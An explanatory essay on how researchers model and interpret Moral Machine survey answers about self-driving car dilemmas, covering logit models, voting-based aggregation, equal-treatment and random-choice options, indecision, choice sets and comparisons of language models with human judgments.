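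The size of a weight also means little except in comparison with other weights in the same model, because doubling every utility and halving b gives exactly the same predictions. And if respondents disagree, a single set of weights may not describe any of them. A model fitted to the number-first and age-first respondents together would give age almost no weight, although everyone in the example has a definite view about it.

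### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

The logit model has a further property that matters whenever the number of options changes. If we divide the probability of one option by the probability of another, the sum at the bottom of the formula cancels out:

P(a) / P(c) = exp(b × [U(a) − U(c)])

In a logit model, the ratio of the probabilities of choosing two options depends only on those two options, whatever else is available. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow's condition for voting rules has the same name but concerns how a group ranks options.

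The property is often reasonable, but fails when options are close substitutes. For example, suppose a car can either stay on course and kill a pedestrian or swerve left into a wall and kill its passenger. If half of respondents choose each option, the model gives the two options equal utility. If there is also an identical wall on the right, swerving right has the same result as swerving left and therefore the same utility, so the model gives each of the three options a probability of one third. The predicted chance that the passenger is sacrificed rises from a half to two thirds. Real respondents would probably still divide evenly between the pedestrian and the passenger, and those who sacrifice the passenger would pick a wall at random, giving probabilities of a half, a quarter and a quarter.

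Statisticians can avoid the error by grouping similar options or by allowing their random components to be correlated. But they have to know which options respondents regard as similar, and they can't learn this directly from the Moral Machine because it never offers more than two options at a time. Researchers must also specify the choice set for the formula, and if they list the wrong options, the estimated weights can be wrong.

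### From weights to a decision procedure

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018), Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues used the Moral Machine answers of 1.3 million people to build a procedure that could make the car's decision. They used each person's choices to learn a model of that person's preferences, including preferences about dilemmas the person never saw. They then combined the models into a summary of the whole population. When a car faces a dilemma, it uses the summary to work out how the voters would rank the available options, and a voting rule selects the winner.

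Like the logit model, each individual model treats an option's utility as a weighted sum of its features plus random noise, but here the noise follows a bell curve. To form the summary, the researchers averaged the weights of all voters. They also proved that, under their model, a broad class of voting rules, including the Borda count, selects the option with the highest average utility, even though different rules can normally elect different winners. The car therefore needs to calculate only one score per option instead of simulating an election with a million voters, which would take too long.

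Averaging voters' weights can let a minority with strong preferences override the majority. If 60% of voters give youth a weight of −1 and 40% give it +3, the average is +0.6. A car following the average would always spare the younger of two otherwise identical groups, against the wishes of 60% of voters. Because these models fix the amount of noise, voters who answer consistently also receive larger weights than those who hesitate or make mistakes. Someone with strong convictions can therefore look the same as someone who simply clicks carefully.

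Learning a separate model for each person is difficult if they answered only 13 questions. Richard Kim and colleagues addressed this problem in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, also published in 2018. They described the characters using shared features, such as young and female for a girl, so an answer about a girl also provides information about boys and women. They also assumed that each person's weights vary around the average weights of a group, such as the people of one country, and estimated the individual and group weights together.

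If a visitor saw two age dilemmas and spared the older group in both, the model places their preference somewhere between always sparing the old, as those two answers alone suggest, and the group average. The estimate moves closer to the visitor's own answers as more come in. This is usually a better guess when data are scarce, but it makes people with unusual views look more conventional than they are until they have answered many questions.

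Both procedures use weighted sums, which can miss important interactions between attributes. For instance, people might hold an adult responsible for crossing illegally but excuse a child, so the effect of illegal crossing would depend on age. Hainmueller and colleagues showed how to estimate interactions, but researchers have to decide which ones to look for. Nine attributes already form 36 pairs, and an interaction can involve more than two attributes.

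Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths developed a way to search for patterns in people's choices that a simple model misses in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*. Researchers traditionally look for dilemmas where the model's predictions differ most from people's answers, but large differences can easily occur by chance when few people have seen a dilemma. If a model correctly predicts an even split and ten people answer, at least eight will choose the same side about 11% of the time. The Moral Machine's number dilemmas have about 21 million versions but received only about 6 million decisions, so many of the large differences could be due to chance.

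The researchers therefore trained a neural network on much of the data. Such a network can learn complicated patterns and smooth out chance variation, but its workings are hard to interpret. They compared the simple model's predictions with the network's instead of with the raw answers. Where the two disagreed most, the simple model was probably missing a predictable pattern, so they looked for an explanation, added it to the model and repeated the process.

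This led them to supplement the values of individual characters with principles that apply to whole groups, such as a preference when one group is older than the other. They also found that the usual priority of humans over animals weakened when the human was a criminal, and that respondents held children less responsible than adults for crossing illegally. The separate sample of paid participants showed the same patterns. The revised model describes people's judgments more accurately, but that does not necessarily make it a better rule for cars. For example, valuing criminals less improves its predictions, but someone still has to decide whether a car should value them less.

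All of these methods rank the options, so one always wins, even if many people find it unacceptable. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) instead studies how to decide which options a society should permit at all. Each person states how much they like every option and which ones they accept. The result is a list of permitted options, which may include all of them or none.

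One proposal is to exclude an option if too few people accept it, if it burdens a minority disproportionately, or if a clearly better option exists. Under the minority rule, a group can block an option if all its members reject it and they all prefer a large enough share of the other options. The smaller the group, the larger this share must be, so a group containing 30% of people must agree that more than 70% of the options are better.

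For example, suppose that 100 people consider four rules for a car: stay on course, choose at random, save the larger group, or save the younger group. Seventy accept the rule that favours the young, so it would pass a majority vote. The other 30 all rank it last, so they agree that three of the four rules, or 75%, are better, and they can block it. If only 15 of them ranked it last and the others put it third, the 30 would agree on at most two better rules and could not block it. The method thus distinguishes a united minority with a serious objection from scattered disapproval.

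Dong and colleagues also designed a version in which an option's level of approval affects how easily a minority can block it, as a compromise between minority protection and majority support. They tested various methods on five datasets that included elections, evaluations of AI and moral decisions. Methods that did not guarantee one of the principles violated it in every dataset. To use this approach for cars, researchers would need to ask people which outcomes or rules they accept, because the Moral Machine's forced choices cannot supply that information.

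### Scoring language models against human answers

Moral Machine weights have also become a yardstick for AI systems that do not drive cars. In 2023, researchers released *Data and code on the Moral Machine experiment on large language models*, which covers early chatbots such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 versions of language models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. Each one judged 10,000 written dilemmas, or 5,000 if it reasoned at length before answering. Takemoto calculated nine AMCEs for each model and measured how far they were from the human ones:

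D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

Here m₁ to m₉ are the model's AMCEs and h₁ to h₉ are those of the Moral Machine's visitors. Larger models were generally closer to the human figures, but a tenfold increase in size reduced the distance by only about 21%. Models that reasoned at length were also closer, particularly among the smaller ones. After accounting for size, Takemoto found no further improvement in newer models.

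Takemoto interprets a smaller distance as better alignment with human moral preferences. The distance shows how closely a model's average tendencies resemble those of the website's visitors, which is useful for detecting a model with very unusual priorities. But the human figures are averages over people who disagree, so they are a strange target for a single decision-maker. A model that always spared the young would have an AMCE of 1 for age, 0.51 away from the human figure. An impartial model, which ignored personal characteristics, would have an AMCE of 0 and be 0.49 away. Both would be farther from the human figure than a model that spared the young in three out of four dilemmas, chosen at random, because its AMCE would be about 0.5. A model that follows a firm principle may therefore score worse than one that chooses inconsistently.

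The distance also doesn't show the direction of a difference. The human AMCE for staying on course is 0.06, so models with AMCEs of 0.26 and −0.14 would both be 0.2 away, although only the second prefers to swerve. Because each AMCE is an average, two models can also have identical scores but treat particular dilemmas differently. For example, one might excuse children but not adults for crossing illegally, while the other treats all ages alike.

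*SimBench* avoids some of these problems by comparing models' predictions with people's answers question by question. If 70% of people choose one option, a model should predict 70%. A score of 100 means a perfect match, and 0 means no better than assuming that all answers are equally common. Across 20 datasets, including the Moral Machine, the best of 45 models scored 40.8. Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions for questions on which people largely agree, but worsened them for questions on which people were divided. People are divided on many moral dilemmas, so a model could predict broad averages well and still misrepresent how people disagree.

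Others have used the Moral Machine data to test whether language models adapt to different cultures. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* changed the question from whom to spare to whom a robot should help first, such as a child or a grandparent in distress. The researchers collected 57,600 decisions from four models in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They checked whether the models' preferences varied between countries in the same order as the human ones, without expecting the sizes to match. This is sensible, since a preference about who should die may not carry over to who should get help first. The models followed the human pattern much less well in Chinese and Japanese than in English and Spanish. The researchers treated the human data as a record of statistical tendencies, not as a standard of right and wrong.

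Researchers can also start with the values and see what answers they produce. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used simple economic games to train two versions of GPT-4o. They trained one to pursue its own interests and the other to also consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Both then favoured saving more lives in dilemmas about self-driving cars. But when the researchers asked about buying such a car, the self-interested version was less willing if family members would be at risk, while the other gave the same answer whoever the passengers were. Asking only whom the car should save would have missed this difference.

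## What happens when respondents get a third option?

A Moral Machine visitor who thinks cars should ignore gender still has to choose between a picture in which women die and one in which men die. Bigman and Gray suspected that this forced choice was why visitors seemed to want cars that favour women, the young and people of high status. Such favouritism conflicts with the principle of equal treatment, which appears in the US Constitution, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and a German ethics code for automated driving. In 2019, Bigman and Gray ran three studies to see what people would choose if equal treatment was an option.

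### Equal treatment as an answer

The main study used the quasi-representative samples from the United States and the United Kingdom. Each person saw one of two versions of the questions, chosen at random. After Bigman and Gray excluded 647 people who failed an attention check, 1,129 participants remained in the forced-choice version and 1,223 in the version that allowed equal treatment. Each policy question dealt with one attribute, and together the questions covered every Moral Machine attribute except species.

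When respondents had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% wanted cars to save women. With equal treatment as a third option, 97.9% chose it. Equal treatment was also the most popular answer to every other question except whether to save more people or fewer. About 80% chose it when the question was whether to save children or elderly people.

The two gender figures are compatible. Only 2.1% of people in the second group wanted cars to favour either gender. If the two groups were alike, at least 85.6% of people would save women when forced to choose but would prefer cars to ignore gender. These people would be using gender as a tie-breaker only because the question gives them no other basis for choosing.

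Bigman and Gray described their forced-choice results as a close match to the Moral Machine's. The results agree in direction but differ in the size of the preference for sparing women. The Moral Machine's national estimates imply that visitors spared women in roughly 50% to 65% of decisions, far below the 87.7% in Bigman and Gray's forced-choice results. A likely reason for the gap is that the policy question mentions only gender, so even a faint preference is enough to decide the answer. Moral Machine visitors also see who is crossing legally and who is inside the car, and may decide on those grounds.

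To show why forced choices can mislead, Bigman and Gray imagined a Moral Machine that made people choose between black and white victims. The combined answers might reveal a racial bias, but that would not mean that people want cars on the road that act on it. They argued that the same holds for gender, age and status. The analogy is strong for gender and status but weaker for age. Everyone who lives long enough is both young and old, so a rule that favours the young could benefit each person at some point, whereas a rule that favours women never benefits men.

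In another of the studies, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions depended only on structural features of the situation, such as how many people would die and whether the car would have to swerve. The other car's decisions also depended on personal features such as age, gender and status. Of the respondents, 89.9% chose the car that ignored personal features. This question is closer to a regulator's decision than a question about a single crash is, but it also forces a choice between two packages of features. Respondents who wanted a car to spare children but ignore gender and status could not say so, and might well have chosen the impartial car as the lesser evil. The result is therefore good evidence that respondents opposed using all the personal features together, but weak evidence that they opposed using age alone.

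### The missing word "kill"

In their reply, Awad and colleagues agreed that how researchers measure preferences can affect the results, but they objected to the wording of the third answer. The other two answers were for cars to "kill" one group and save the other. The third was for cars to "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally", with no mention that somebody would still die. Awad and colleagues suggested that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would be just as accurate and much less attractive.

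Bigman and Gray anticipated part of this objection. In their remaining study, with 843 participants from the United States, the third option was for cars to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it when the people differed in gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) or status (84.7%). The exception was when they differed in whether they were obeying the law, and 53.1% preferred to spare those crossing legally.

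When Awad and colleagues compared the two versions, the share choosing equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower with the new wording on half of the questions. The wording may not explain the whole drop, because the main study used quasi-representative samples from two countries and the reworded one used a convenience sample from Mechanical Turk. Either way, the objection undermines the result for legal crossing but not those for gender, fitness and status.

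Awad and colleagues also argued that the Moral Machine let people be impartial in practice. Every dilemma varied at least two attributes, so a visitor who thought age should not count could decide on other grounds. If millions of visitors had ignored age, it would have come last among the nine preferences.

If 80% of the Moral Machine's visitors had ignored age and the rest had always saved the young, the AMCE for age would have been 0.2, not 0.49. Either the visitors were much keener on saving the young than Bigman and Gray's participants, or many people who would have chosen equal treatment spared the young anyway. The second explanation is plausible, because the victims' ages are the most conspicuous difference between the pictures in an age dilemma, and a visitor who ignores them may have no strong reason to prefer either outcome.

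### Half a million sliders

Awad and colleagues had their own evidence on equal treatment from the sliders on the Moral Machine website. Each of the nine attributes had a slider, which let respondents give an impartial answer without any loaded words. More than 99% of those who saw the page, or 585,531 people, moved at least one slider.

Visitors' slider answers mostly matched their choices in the dilemmas. For saving humans, more lives, younger people and those crossing legally, positions leaned clearly to one side, and the most common position was not the midpoint. For staying on course and for sparing pedestrians, fit people and women, the midpoint was the most common position, which matches the weak preferences in the dilemmas. The two methods clearly differed only on social status, where visitors tended to spare people of higher status in the dilemmas but favoured equality on the slider.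 Awad and colleagues took this to mean that the dilemmas may have revealed an implicit bias that visitors would be unhappy to see a car act on.

Some of this agreement is weaker evidence than the number of users suggests, because each slider started at a rough estimate of the visitor's preference. The site calculated this estimate from the dilemmas the visitor had just judged. A visitor who had mostly spared the young would find the age marker already close to the baby, and would confirm that preference by leaving it there. Awad and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only people who had moved the slider in question, between 190,862 and 581,496 depending on the attribute, and found the same pattern. But even these people may have stayed too close to where the slider started.

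The status result is more convincing because visitors had to move the marker away from their own earlier choices to reach equality. For age, the starting positions favoured the original finding, so the slider results are weaker confirmation of it.

The midpoint also had no label, so people who put the marker there might have wanted equal treatment, considered the attribute unimportant or had no opinion. Other positions are ambiguous too. A marker halfway between the midpoint and the baby could mean that a car should always save the baby when all else is equal but that other attributes can override age, or it could mean that the car should save the baby more often than not.

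### What "equally" leaves open

Suppose a woman is in the path of a self-driving car with failed brakes, and swerving would kill a man. Treating them equally means the car may not base its decision on gender, but this does not settle whether it should swerve. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argued in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that earlier studies had conflated impartiality with decision rules, and that surveys should separate them. Impartiality means deciding without regard to the personal characteristics of those at risk. A decision rule is an instruction that settles what the car does.

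They took their concept of impartiality from the philosopher Bernard Gert, who defined a choice as impartial if a certain kind of consideration has no influence on it. Many different programs can satisfy this definition, because it specifies only what a program must ignore. The table applies four impartial rules to the case of the woman and the man, and to a case in which three people are ahead of the car and one is to the side.

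| Decision rule | One woman ahead, one man to the side | Three people ahead, one to the side |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on course | The woman dies | Three people die |
| Choose at random | Each has a 50% chance of dying | One or three people die, with equal probability |
| Alternate between staying and swerving | The woman or the man dies, depending on what the car did last time | One or three people die, depending on what the car did last time |
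| Save the most lives | The rule gives no answer | One person dies |

Paulo and colleagues noted that staying on course is impartial but not equal in every sense, since the woman has no chance of survival because of where she is standing. The rule could also affect some groups more than others. If elderly people take longer to cross the road and so are more often in a car's path, a car that always stays on course would kill them more often, even without registering their age.

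Some cases need a combination of rules. In one example, a car is about to hit a mother and her child. Swerving left would kill only the child, swerving right would kill only the mother, and staying on course would kill both. Under the rule to save the most lives, the car should swerve, but the rule doesn't determine the direction. Choosing randomly among all three options carries a one in three chance of killing both people. The car can avoid this by ruling out staying on course before choosing randomly between swerving left and swerving right.

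Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that this concept of impartiality is narrow. On a broader view, an impartial decision may consider morally relevant differences, such as a doctor's usefulness to society. But then people have to agree on which differences are relevant, which is much of what the surveys were meant to find out.

### Three impartial rules compared

In November 2023, Paulo and colleagues tested three of these rules on 102 people. The dilemmas involved a man and a woman, a doctor and a homeless person, or a child and an elderly person. Each dilemma came in three versions, in which the third answer was to stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. Every participant answered all nine questions in random order. The wording also addressed the objection about the missing word. For example, the answer about alternating stated that the car would sometimes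 kill the doctor and sometimes the homeless person.

Participants chose the impartial answer 68.08% of the time. They chose it most often when it meant staying on course (76.14%), less often when it meant a random choice (66.99%), and least often when it meant alternation (61.11%). Paulo and colleagues suggest that people like inaction because it involves no deliberate decision to kill anyone.

If that explanation is right, some people may choose inaction because they dislike intervening, even if they care little about impartiality. But majorities also chose the other two rules, which are impartial and sometimes require the car to swerve. This suggests that a dislike of intervening doesn't fully explain the support for impartial rules. Participants were never asked to choose between the three rules. The study ranked them by how often each was chosen over the two partial answers, and people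 might rank them differently if they compared them directly.

How often participants chose impartiality depended on the pair of victims. They chose it 89.54% of the time between a man and a woman and 73.53% between a doctor and a homeless person, but only 41.17% between a child and an elderly person. In the other 58.83% of answers to the age questions, they preferred to save the young.

With 102 participants, the percentage for any one question has a margin of error of up to about ten points. The comparisons between rules and between pairs are more reliable, because the same people answered every version. The 48-point difference between gender and age is far too large to come from sampling error. It is less certain that impartiality about age is a minority view.

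Bigman and Gray's participants were much more willing to ignore age, as the table shows.

| Impartial answer offered | Chosen for gender | Chosen for age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both groups equally (Bigman and Gray, main study) | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering personal features (Bigman and Gray, reworded study) | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Follow a specific rule (Paulo and colleagues) | 89.54% | 41.17% |

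Paulo and colleagues think the framing may explain the difference, because "equally" leaves open what will happen, while a specific rule does not. The figures fit this explanation. The share choosing equal treatment falls by 36 points for age but only 8 for gender as the wording becomes more explicit about what the car would do. Someone who likes the idea of equality may hesitate when it means that a coin toss could kill a child. People with no strong preference between men and women have little reason to change their answer when given the same details. But the samples also differ between rows, so a proper test would randomly assign the three wordings to members of the same population.

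Among personal characteristics, the original Moral Machine result thus holds up best for age. Responses to the sliders and in the study with specific rules both suggest that many people want cars to favour the young, even when they can choose impartiality. For gender and status, people generally preferred impartiality in every method that offered it.

### Leaving it to chance

People can also choose whom a car should kill and still be angry at a company that programs it to make that choice. Paulo and colleagues summarise De Freitas and Cikara (2021) as finding that people are outraged by cars that deliberately kill members of a particular group, such as the elderly, even if it is not the group they would rather save. They are less outraged by cars that pick their victims at random. This matters to defenders of the Moral Machine too, since Awad and colleagues wanted to anticipate which deaths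 would offend the public and derail the industry. If outrage is the main concern, a rule that most people pick in a forced choice could still be the wrong one to program.

De Freitas and Cikara concluded that people prefer random choice. Paulo and colleagues interpret the same finding as a preference for impartiality. They think people accept random choice because it ignores who the victims are, and would accept other rules that do the same. Their own results partly support this, since staying on course, another such rule, was more popular than random choice.

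If a car must kill either one person or two, deciding by coin toss kills 1.5 people on average, while always sparing the two kills one. *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas* (Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz, 2021) tested whether people would still choose at random when the groups differ in size. In one experiment, students in a German laboratory did a tedious task for pay, earning €8.70 on average. Each of 50 deciders then had to cancel the real earnings of one person or of two others, or let a computer choose between these outcomes with equal probability. Another 52 students made the same decision hypothetically, and everyone kept their money.

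In the hypothetical version, 55.8% took the money from one person and 34.6% let the computer choose. With real money, the figures were 48% and 46%. The real version measures a revealed preference, which is rare in this field, and it shows that some people choose randomness even when something is at stake, although losing an hour's wages is far less serious than losing one's life. Bodenschatz and colleagues thought that real consequences made random choice more attractive, but the groups were too small to establish that. The 95% confidence intervals for random choice overlap widely (22% to 49% in the hypothetical version and 32% to 61% with real money).

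Deciders knew in advance that they would find out whom they had harmed, so a wish not to know is an unlikely reason for letting the computer choose. They may instead have wanted to avoid responsibility. To examine this, the researchers asked 72 other students to divide 100 points between three deciders according to how moral each decision was. Half gave the most points to the decider who left it to chance, and 45.8% to the one who harmed a single person. Bodenschatz and colleagues concluded that deciders had let the computer choose for moral reasons. The ratings show that many people consider this choice moral, but the raters were not the deciders, some of whom may still have been avoiding responsibility.

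They also gave 389 Americans a scenario in which an empty self-driving car must kill either one or two bystanders. Of these, 67.6% chose to kill one and 30.6% chose to leave it to chance. Another 372 Americans considered a hospital algorithm that must send the only available specialist to one of two patients, a 50-year-old with a 75% chance of survival or a 59-year-old with an 85% chance, and 51.1% preferred a random choice. Random choice is apparently more attractive when neither option is clearly better. However, the hospital scenario also differed from the car scenario in other ways, and participants read it during the COVID-19 pandemic.

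In an online survey of 330 people, *Do Moral Robots Always Fail?* found that respondents considered random decisions the most just and morally right, but slightly more of them said they preferred decisions based on ethical rules.

None of these experiments put the deciders at risk. Bodenschatz (2025), in *Navigating the social dilemma of autonomous systems*, considers whether random choice might narrow the gap between the cars people approve of and the cars they would buy. If the car tossed a coin in the earlier example of one passenger and ten pedestrians, everyone would have a 50% chance of surviving. For the passenger, that is much better than certain death in a car that minimises casualties. But for someone equally likely to be any of the eleven people, it is much worse than the 10 in 11 chance that car would offer.

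### What a coin toss means

When respondents can answer "flip a coin", researchers have to interpret that answer. Analysts often assume that people are undecided only when the two options seem about equally good, so they count each coin toss as half a vote for each side. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption with a different moral choice: which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of dependent children.

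Assuming that undecided respondents would split equally can change who wins. In an example the researchers give, patient X beats patient Y by 10 votes to 6 when everyone has to choose. When the same people can abstain, X gets 4 votes, Y gets 5, and 7 people are undecided. Splitting the undecided votes equally would make Y the winner, by 8.5 to 7.5.

In their first experiment, about 120 people answered 15 such questions. Half of them could choose a coin toss, and did so in 275 of 930 answers. The other half had to pick a patient, and 83% of their votes went to the more popular one. If a coin toss were equivalent to half a vote for each patient, the two groups should have agreed, but counting it that way gives the more popular patient only 77% in the first group. If the two groups had similar views, about 70% of those who preferred a coin toss would have picked the more popular patient in a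 forced choice, so they leaned towards one side but did not want to act on it.

McElfresh and colleagues asked people to choose between two patients who differed only in whether they had three or four drinks. Of the 60 people who had to pick a patient, 54 picked the lighter drinker. Of the 62 who could also choose a coin toss, 35 did so and only 22 picked the lighter drinker. This closely resembles the gender result for cars, where a tiny difference decided the answer only because people had to base their choice on something.

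*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave several language models a similar option, a coin flip. They chose it much less often than people did, regardless of the wording. A model can therefore match human forced choices well without matching how often people would rather not choose.

To find out why people choose the coin, McElfresh and colleagues extended the logit model. Each of the three answers gets a score, and the chance of a coin toss is:

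P(coin) = exp(S₀) / [exp(S₀) + exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)]

S₀ is the score for the coin, and S₁ and S₂ are the scores for the two patients. In the simplest version, S₁ is the first patient's utility minus the second's, S₂ is the reverse, and S₀ is a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 1, someone who sees the patients as equally deserving tosses a coin 58% of the time. If one patient's utility is higher by 2, the figure falls to 27%.

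In other versions, people toss the coin because both patients seem very deserving, because neither seems deserving enough, or because neither is better in every respect. In a second experiment, 132 people each judged 40 pairs of patients with the coin available, and the researchers compared the models on the 106 who used it at least once. The version based on small differences fitted best for 29 people, and the one in which both patients seem very deserving fitted best for 22. A neural network, which isn't based on any particular reason for indecision, fitted best for 30, and the standard logit model for only 5. The researchers fitted each person's model to just 20 answers, so some individual results will be due to chance, but no single reason for indecision fits everyone.

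Why respondents choose the coin flip matters for programming a car. If they see no difference between the victims, almost any impartial rule would satisfy them, including staying on course. If they see a difference but think nobody should act on it, the car must ignore that difference even when its sensors can detect it. If they only want someone else to take responsibility, we can learn little from their answer about what the car should do.

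## Which options do respondents have in mind when they answer?

A respondent's answer is evidence only of what they prefer among the options they had in mind. If researchers are wrong about what those options were, they can draw a confident conclusion from an uninformative answer.

### One answer, two interpretations

Suppose researchers ask an open question about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed, without listing the car's options. Three are feasible. Staying on course kills one person and damages no property. Swerving kills two people and causes one unit of property damage. Scraping along a wall kills nobody but causes one unit of property damage.

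The analyst starts with two hypotheses about the respondent and considers them equally likely. Under the first, a death has a weight of 3 and a unit of damage has a weight of 1. Under the second, the weights are reversed. The table shows the utility of each option under both hypotheses.

| Option | Deaths | Damage | Utility if deaths matter more | Utility if damage matters more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
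| Stay on course | 1 | 0 | −3 | −1 |
| Swerve | 2 | 1 | −7 | −5 |
| Scrape the wall | 0 | 1 | −1 | −3 |

The respondent thinks only of staying and swerving, and says the car should stay. Staying is better than swerving by 4 under both hypotheses, so the logit model with b = 1 gives this answer a probability of 98% under each. The answer is therefore not evidence for either hypothesis over the other, and the analyst should still consider them equally likely.

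If the analyst assumes that the respondent also thought of the wall, the probabilities are very different:

P(stay, if deaths matter more) = exp(−3) / [exp(−3) + exp(−7) + exp(−1)] ≈ 0.12

P(stay, if damage matters more) = exp(−1) / [exp(−1) + exp(−5) + exp(−3)] ≈ 0.87

Someone who cared mainly about deaths would probably have chosen the wall, so staying now suggests that the respondent cares about damage. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that damage matters more to this respondent is 0.87 / (0.87 + 0.12), or about 88%. But the respondent may care far more about deaths and never have thought of the wall.

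A larger sample makes the mistake worse. If a second respondent gives the same answer for the same reason, and the analyst assumes both respondents have the same weights, the analyst's confidence rises to about 98%.

### Consideration sets

Economists and marketing researchers call a person's considered options a consideration set. The economist Charles Manski gave a general formula for choices from an unknown set in 1977:

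P(i) = sum over all C of Q(C) × P(i, given C)

Here Q(C) is the probability that the person chooses from the set C, and P(i, given C) is the probability of choosing option i from that set. An ordinary logit model is the special case in which the analyst is certain which set the person chooses from.

In the example, the analyst might think there is a 50% chance that the respondent thought of the wall. The probability of staying is then 0.55 if deaths matter more (the average of 0.98 and 0.12) and 0.92 if damage matters more (the average of 0.98 and 0.87). This uncertainty about the options should lower the analyst's confidence that damage matters more from 88% to 63%.

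Q(C) is hard to find. If hardly anyone chooses the wall, people may dislike it or may not think of it, and their answers alone may not be enough to tell which. The economists Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti showed that researchers can use a simple model to tell these explanations apart if people choose from varying lists of options. In their model, a person notices each available option with some fixed probability and then chooses the best of those noticed.

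Suppose everyone would most like the car to scrape the wall, then to stay, and least like it to swerve. Everyone notices staying, but only 20% notice the wall, so 20% choose the wall and 80% choose to stay. A researcher fitting a standard logit model would conclude that staying is more attractive. But if researchers remove the wall from the list, the share for staying rises to 100%. If they remove staying instead, the share for the wall remains 20%. In a logit model, removing either option would raise the other's share. The asymmetry shows that people prefer the wall whenever they notice it.

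This method assumes that the chance of noticing an option does not depend on what else is on the list, which may be wrong if, say, a picture of a child draws attention away from the other options. It also requires researchers to present the same crash with different sets of options, whereas most crash surveys show each respondent only two options.

### How much harm a wrong assumption does

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied this problem for robots that learn what people want by watching them. In their opening example, a shop sells two packets of peanuts. One is expensive and flashy, and the other is cheaper, duller and contains more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will infer that people like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

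They call this choice set misspecification and divide it into five classes, according to how the robot's assumed options differ from the person's actual ones and whether the person's options included the best one available. The best option is in both sets in the classes that begin with A, and only in the robot's set in those that begin with B. The table includes the mean regret from their simulations. Regret is how much worse the robot performs, by the person's true preferences, than if it had assumed the right options. A negative figure means that the mistake helped.

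| Class | How the robot's assumed options differ from the person's | Did the person consider the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Some are missing | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Some are added | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some are missing and some are added | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Some are added | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Some are missing and some are added | No | 2.059 |

The simulations used four gridworlds, artificial maps of 20 by 20 squares. A robot starts in the top left corner and earns a reward for reaching the bottom right. Some squares contain lava, and the robot does not know how much the person dislikes lava or how much each extra step matters. A simulated person demonstrates the best route in their own choice set. The robot then infers the person's preferences twice, once with the correct choice set and once with a wrong one, and plans a route from each inference. Freedman and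 colleagues ran 24 comparisons for each class, using randomly generated choice sets.

The median regret was zero in every class, so the wrong assumption often made no difference to the robot's route. The averages for A1 and A2 cancel out because swapping the robot's set and the person's turns a harmful case in one class into an equally helpful case in the other. Freedman and colleagues proved that the expected regret is zero whenever each case and its swapped version are equally likely and the person would choose the same thing from either set.

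The crash example belongs to class B2 if the respondent really cares more about deaths, because the analyst has added the wall and the wall is the best option. If the respondent cares more about damage, staying is best and the example belongs to class A2. In that case, the analyst's mistake happens to lead towards the truth.

Class B3 is worse because the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's set. In one simulation, the person knows only two poor routes and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumes a set in which every other route is shorter and has less lava, so it infers that the person likes lava and long walks. Similarly, if a respondent preferred staying on course to swerving, but an analyst thought the alternative was to brake safely to a stop, the respondent would appear to want somebody to die.

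The mean for B3 is nine times that for B2, but this ratio is rough because a few disasters, including one with a regret of 24.7, produced most of the B3 mean. That mean comes from only 24 comparisons and has a standard error of about 1.3. The explanation of how B3 goes wrong is more convincing than the exact ratio.

In a separate test, the researchers replaced the random choice sets with one based on a plausible human habit. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, perhaps because "goal" suggests an end point, and overlooked a route that avoided the lava. This omission led to a regret of 0.666, about three times the B2 average.

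These are toy environments with two or three features, and the simulated people always choose the best option they know about. Freedman and colleagues acknowledged that random choice sets are unrealistic and that they still needed to test their conclusions in more complex settings. Their results show that the kind of mistake matters. They don't show how often survey respondents have different options in mind from the ones researchers assume, or how large the resulting errors would be for a car.

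They suggested that robots should err on the side of assuming a large choice set, since this makes the worst errors, those in class B3, less likely. But it can also cause the error in the crash example, where the analyst added an option that the respondent had missed. They also noted that some mistakes are easy to detect, because if a person chooses something outside the robot's assumed set, the set must be wrong. A forced choice removes this warning, because the recorded answer is always one that the researchers expected.

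### Does listing the options solve the problem?

Defenders of the surveys can reasonably reply that a shopper may overlook a packet of peanuts, but a Moral Machine visitor sees both outcomes side by side. If the only possible answers are staying and swerving, nobody can choose the wall, so whether anyone thought of it seems irrelevant. Freedman and colleagues likewise treat two displayed routes as the whole choice set when a person judges which one is better.

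This reply deals with the problem of overlooked options, provided that respondents look at both pictures. But the researchers control only how the options are described. Respondents may not believe that the brakes have failed completely, may doubt that everyone in the car's path will die, or may treat the question as one about a general rule. They are then choosing between two options that differ from the ones the researchers will analyse.

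Doubts about a scenario's stated outcomes can look like a moral preference. Suppose a survey describes a car that must kill either three pedestrians or its three passengers, and a respondent wants as few deaths as possible. Remembering seat belts and airbags, the respondent thinks each passenger would have a 60% chance of dying if the car swerved, and each pedestrian a 90% chance if it stayed on course. Swerving then leads to 1.8 expected deaths and staying on course to 2.7, so the respondent chooses to swerve. The researchers record a preference for pedestrians over passengers, although the respondent values them equally.

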